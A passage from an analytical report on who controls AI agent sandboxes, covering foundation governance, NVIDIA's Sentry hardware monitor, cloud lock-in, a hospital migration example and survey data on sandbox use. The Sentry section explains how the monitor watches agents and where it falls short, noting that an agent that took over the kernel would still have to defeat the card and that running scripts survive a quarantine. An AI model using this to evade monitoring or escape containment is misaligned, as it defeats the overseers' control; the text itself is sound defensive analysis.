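That hesitation is reasonable, because a company that controls a project can close its code. Prasakis notes that Daytona, one of the sandbox products compared earlier, moved its code into private repositories in June 2026. Users can keep an old open-source copy, but they can no longer count on public fixes. Such a withdrawal is much harder when a foundation owns the name and the official repository.

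A foundation holds none of the five powers over a particular agent. CNCF (2026) describes a technical committee that sets its technical vision, a governing board that handles budgets and marketing, and an advisory board that represents users. None of them chooses the default runtime in Google's cloud, approves a customer's exceptions or keeps a customer's logs. Cloud providers can also add their own features. TechInformed reported that when Google launched Agent Sandbox, it offered Pod Snapshots, which saves and restores running pods, only on its own Kubernetes service.

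NVIDIA contributed OpenShell to the same foundation five days after Google's announcement. Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, writes that OpenShell "will be governed by the organizations building it into their products". Those organizations are mostly suppliers, so a hospital that only uses OpenShell would have little say unless it lent the project an engineer.

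Neutral ownership also matters less if one company still employs most of the engineers. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) raises a similar doubt about a security consortium that a single company largely directs. A buyer can check by counting how many of a project's maintainers work for its original owner.

### NVIDIA's monitoring hardware

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. It combines OpenShell with a hardware monitor called Sentry, which is unrelated to the gVisor kernel of the same name. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenShell can be extended to computers from Arm and Intel, and that Sentry is optional.

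Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and software. In NVIDIA's design, this card is on the server's only path to the model (NVIDIA, 2026). When an agent queries the model, a proxy on the card inspects the request and the reply and applies the access policy. Sentry also reads the memory of the agent's container or microVM from outside to look for tampering and misbehavior. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

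An agent that took over the server's kernel would still have to defeat the card to turn Sentry off, which is an advantage over monitoring software on the server itself. Cutting the path to the model prevents the agent from choosing further actions. But a script that is already running doesn't need the model, so a quarantine must also stop the script or block its other connections.

The messages that Sentry inspects can include anything the agent has read, such as patient records, so whoever holds its logs may hold the organization's most sensitive data. That could be a company other than the server's owner. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike's security software is built into OpenShell at four enforcement points, and that Palo Alto Networks enforces rules on BlueField hardware. This division keeps the chip maker from controlling everything, but a customer whose agent stops working may have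 to ask three companies which of them blocked it.

Users can also gain the power to grant exceptions. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its chat service, Slack, where users can approve or reject an agent's request for more access. This is quicker than asking a security team, but a chat message is as easy to approve without reading as a coding agent's permission prompt. OpenShell's policy checker is a partial remedy because, according to NVIDIA (2026), it can verify that a policy stays within limits set by the organization. Users could then grant small exceptions in chat, while only the security team could raise the limits.

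NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* gives the technical case for this arrangement. Developers design many frameworks to be modified, so a framework cannot reliably protect its own controls against such changes. NVIDIA concludes that the framework should guide what an agent tries, while the environment beneath the framework should have final authority.

The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't settle who should own that environment. NVIDIA divides the software around an agent into five layers and names its own products as examples in three of them: NemoClaw for packaging and defaults, OpenShell for isolation and policy, and Dynamo for serving models. These examples show how much of an agent's environment one company could supply, though they don't measure market share.

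### The container precedent

Bradstock compares the donations to the neutral governance that Kubernetes and CNCF brought to containers in the 2010s. Docker released its container software in 2013 and soon controlled both the usual format for container images and the runtime, the program that ran them. In December 2014, a smaller company, CoreOS, announced a rival runtime and an open specification. The following June, the two companies joined Google and others in founding what became the Open Container Initiative, and Docker contributed its format and its runtime, runc.

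Control spread beyond Docker. In 2022, Kubernetes removed its built-in support for Docker's engine, and clusters switched to containerd or another manager without rebuilding their images. But cloud providers also gained power. Many companies now rent Kubernetes from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which decide what runtimes and network features to include.

Market pressure made container formats compatible because customers noticed every failure. If a new runtime cannot read an image, the program does not start and someone fixes the problem. Market pressure will do much less for protection that customers cannot see, because convert.py runs just as well in a new sandbox with a weaker boundary.

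A customer who leaves a provider can also take a copy of a container image, but enforcement is continuing work, and the customer cannot take the provider's patching or the staff who respond to alerts at night. Docker's format was already so common by 2015 that the industry could simply adopt it, and no format for agents' policies or logs is as common now. Containers also ran on ordinary servers, while Sentry requires a particular network card.

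### Dispersal or concentration

Supporters of shared interfaces argue that such interfaces disperse control. If an agent framework enforces its own limits, a company that wants better enforcement has to replace the whole framework. With a shared interface, it can keep the framework and change the sandbox. A supplier that raises prices or neglects patches then risks losing customers, which can deter suppliers from doing either even if few customers leave. Perot and Chen offer some evidence that customers use this freedom to choose. Only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general-purpose computing on gVisor, but bug reports show that many users install gVisor themselves on other large clouds.

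The opposing argument is that shared interfaces move decisions from many framework makers to a few infrastructure owners. NVIDIA (2026) compares agent sandboxes to web browsers, which made the web safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its developers. The comparison supports both sides, because a handful of browser makers now decide what every website may do on a visitor's computer.

Large operators also have a cost advantage. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) states that an agent can spend 90 to 95% of an interactive session waiting for a model, an outside service or a person. Agent Substrate lets such agents share servers, and a larger group needs fewer servers per agent. Suppose each of n agents needs a worker 10% of the time, independently of the others. Average demand is 0.1n workers, with a standard deviation of 0.3√n. An operator who supplies the average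 plus three standard deviations will rarely keep an agent waiting, and the spare capacity this requires grows more slowly than the number of agents.

| Agents | Average demand | Workers supplied | Workers per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 0.11 |

The larger operator needs about a quarter as many workers per agent. In practice, the gap is smaller because many agents are busy during the same office hours, but it is still large enough that many organizations will rent sandboxes even though the software is free.

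Concentration also spreads the effects of a single flaw. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that researchers disclosed a critical container escape in NVIDIA's container software in 2025, and warns that such a flaw is "an industry-wide risk" when the code is beneath nearly every AI workload. But a shared component gets more scrutiny, and one fix can repair it for everyone. If every company built its own sandbox, many would be weak, and an agent would only have to escape the one it was in.

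Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is for customers to leave. A few large owners are tolerable if customers can move without losing their protection, but much less so otherwise.

### A hospital changes cloud provider

A hospital might use an agent to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The agent reads patient records and is allowed to contact one outside service, a drug database. It runs in an Agent Sandbox with gVisor on Google's Kubernetes service, and the hospital wants to move it to another cloud.

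| | What the hospital can take | What it may lose or have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The image, and its sandbox requests if the new cluster supports the same version of Agent Sandbox | Sessions saved with Pod Snapshots |
| Policy | The decisions: which records, which service, which key | Rules in the provider's own format, key storage, internal addresses |
| Logs | Copies of the old entries | Alerts and searches, and perhaps proof that nobody altered the old entries |
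| Protection level | The written requirement and its tests | The boundary itself |

The hospital can move its policy to a new provider only if it planned for that. It must completely rewrite any rules it wrote in Google's own format for domain names. If it used OpenShell, it can keep most of the rules and connect them to the new provider's servers and key storage. It then depends on OpenShell instead of a cloud provider's format, which is better because it can run OpenShell itself. NVIDIA and Google are also working to make OpenShell run with Agent Substrate, both in clouds and in customers' own buildings. The hospital should still test every rule after the move because, for example, an internal address that led to the records system in the old network may lead to something else in the new one.

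The hospital may need its logs years later, when a patient asks who saw a record. It should copy them to its own storage every day, because an export on the last day depends on the goodwill of a provider it is leaving. It should also keep the certificates needed to verify the logs' signatures. If Sentry produced some of the records on a rented server, the hospital must also ask the cloud provider for those.

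The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles cloud customers to take their data when they switch providers, including metadata that their use of the service generated. Providers may withhold trade secrets, so they and their customers could disagree about whether this covers internal security logs. The Act does not require the new provider to isolate an agent as well as the old one did.

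The protection level is the easiest of these to lose without noticing. If the new cluster has no runtime named "gvisor", Kubernetes rejects the sandbox. A hurried engineer might delete the line that specifies the runtime, and the agent would then keep checking prescriptions in an ordinary container. The hospital could instead install gVisor itself, but would have to keep it patched. gVisor might also run more slowly there, because Google uses internal Linux changes that other users lack. A microVM from the new provider may be simpler, if it passes the same tests.

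Someone also has to decide what happens when an enforcement component fails. NVIDIA recommends that systems switch to a safer state approved in advance, and notes that where availability is critical, this may mean controlled operation instead of an abrupt stop. At the hospital, pharmacists could do the checks by hand. The hospital should arrange this before the move, because the new provider's monitoring may stop agents in different circumstances.

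A prepared hospital can therefore change clouds and keep its policy, its records and an equivalent boundary, as the dispersal argument predicts. Without preparation, it can still move the agent in an afternoon, but it can lose all three. The shared interfaces are the same either way, and the outcome depends mostly on who wrote the policy, kept the logs and specified the protection level before the move.

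### Defaults and voluntary use

Whoever sets the default chooses the boundary for people who never change the settings. Prasakis's survey is evidence of how many people that may be. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 35 had never used a sandbox and seven had stopped using one.

Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and calls the results an informal signal. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

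The survey may also have undercounted sandbox use. Codex turns on its sandbox by default, and 26 of the 68 used Codex, so a few people may have answered "never" without knowing they were using one.

The reasons for not using a sandbox matter more than the exact share of people who don't use one. Of the 35 who had never used one, nine thought the security benefit was not worth the effort, and easier software might persuade them. It would do little for the 21 who had never considered a sandbox, but sandboxing by default would cover them without their having to think about it. Of the 33 people who had tried a sandbox, 26 were still using one, and nine of those 26 reported no significant difficulties. This makes it less likely that a well-designed default would drive people away, although people who chose a sandbox are probably more patient with it than others would be.

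On company laptops, the employer can set the default by starting every agent in a sandbox. NVIDIA recommends something similar, because an agent that has to request a sandbox can decline to use one. On a personal computer, the framework maker usually sets the default. An operating system maker such as Apple or Microsoft could apply one default to every agent, which would improve containment but give that company power over which agents can work on computers running its system. Users would need a way to grant exceptions, or the company could use the default to exclude competitors.

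Several of Prasakis's respondents asked for sandboxes that were "nearly invisible". That is a good goal for everyday work, but users of an invisible sandbox may not notice if an update removes it. The agent's window could show which boundary is active and who last changed it.
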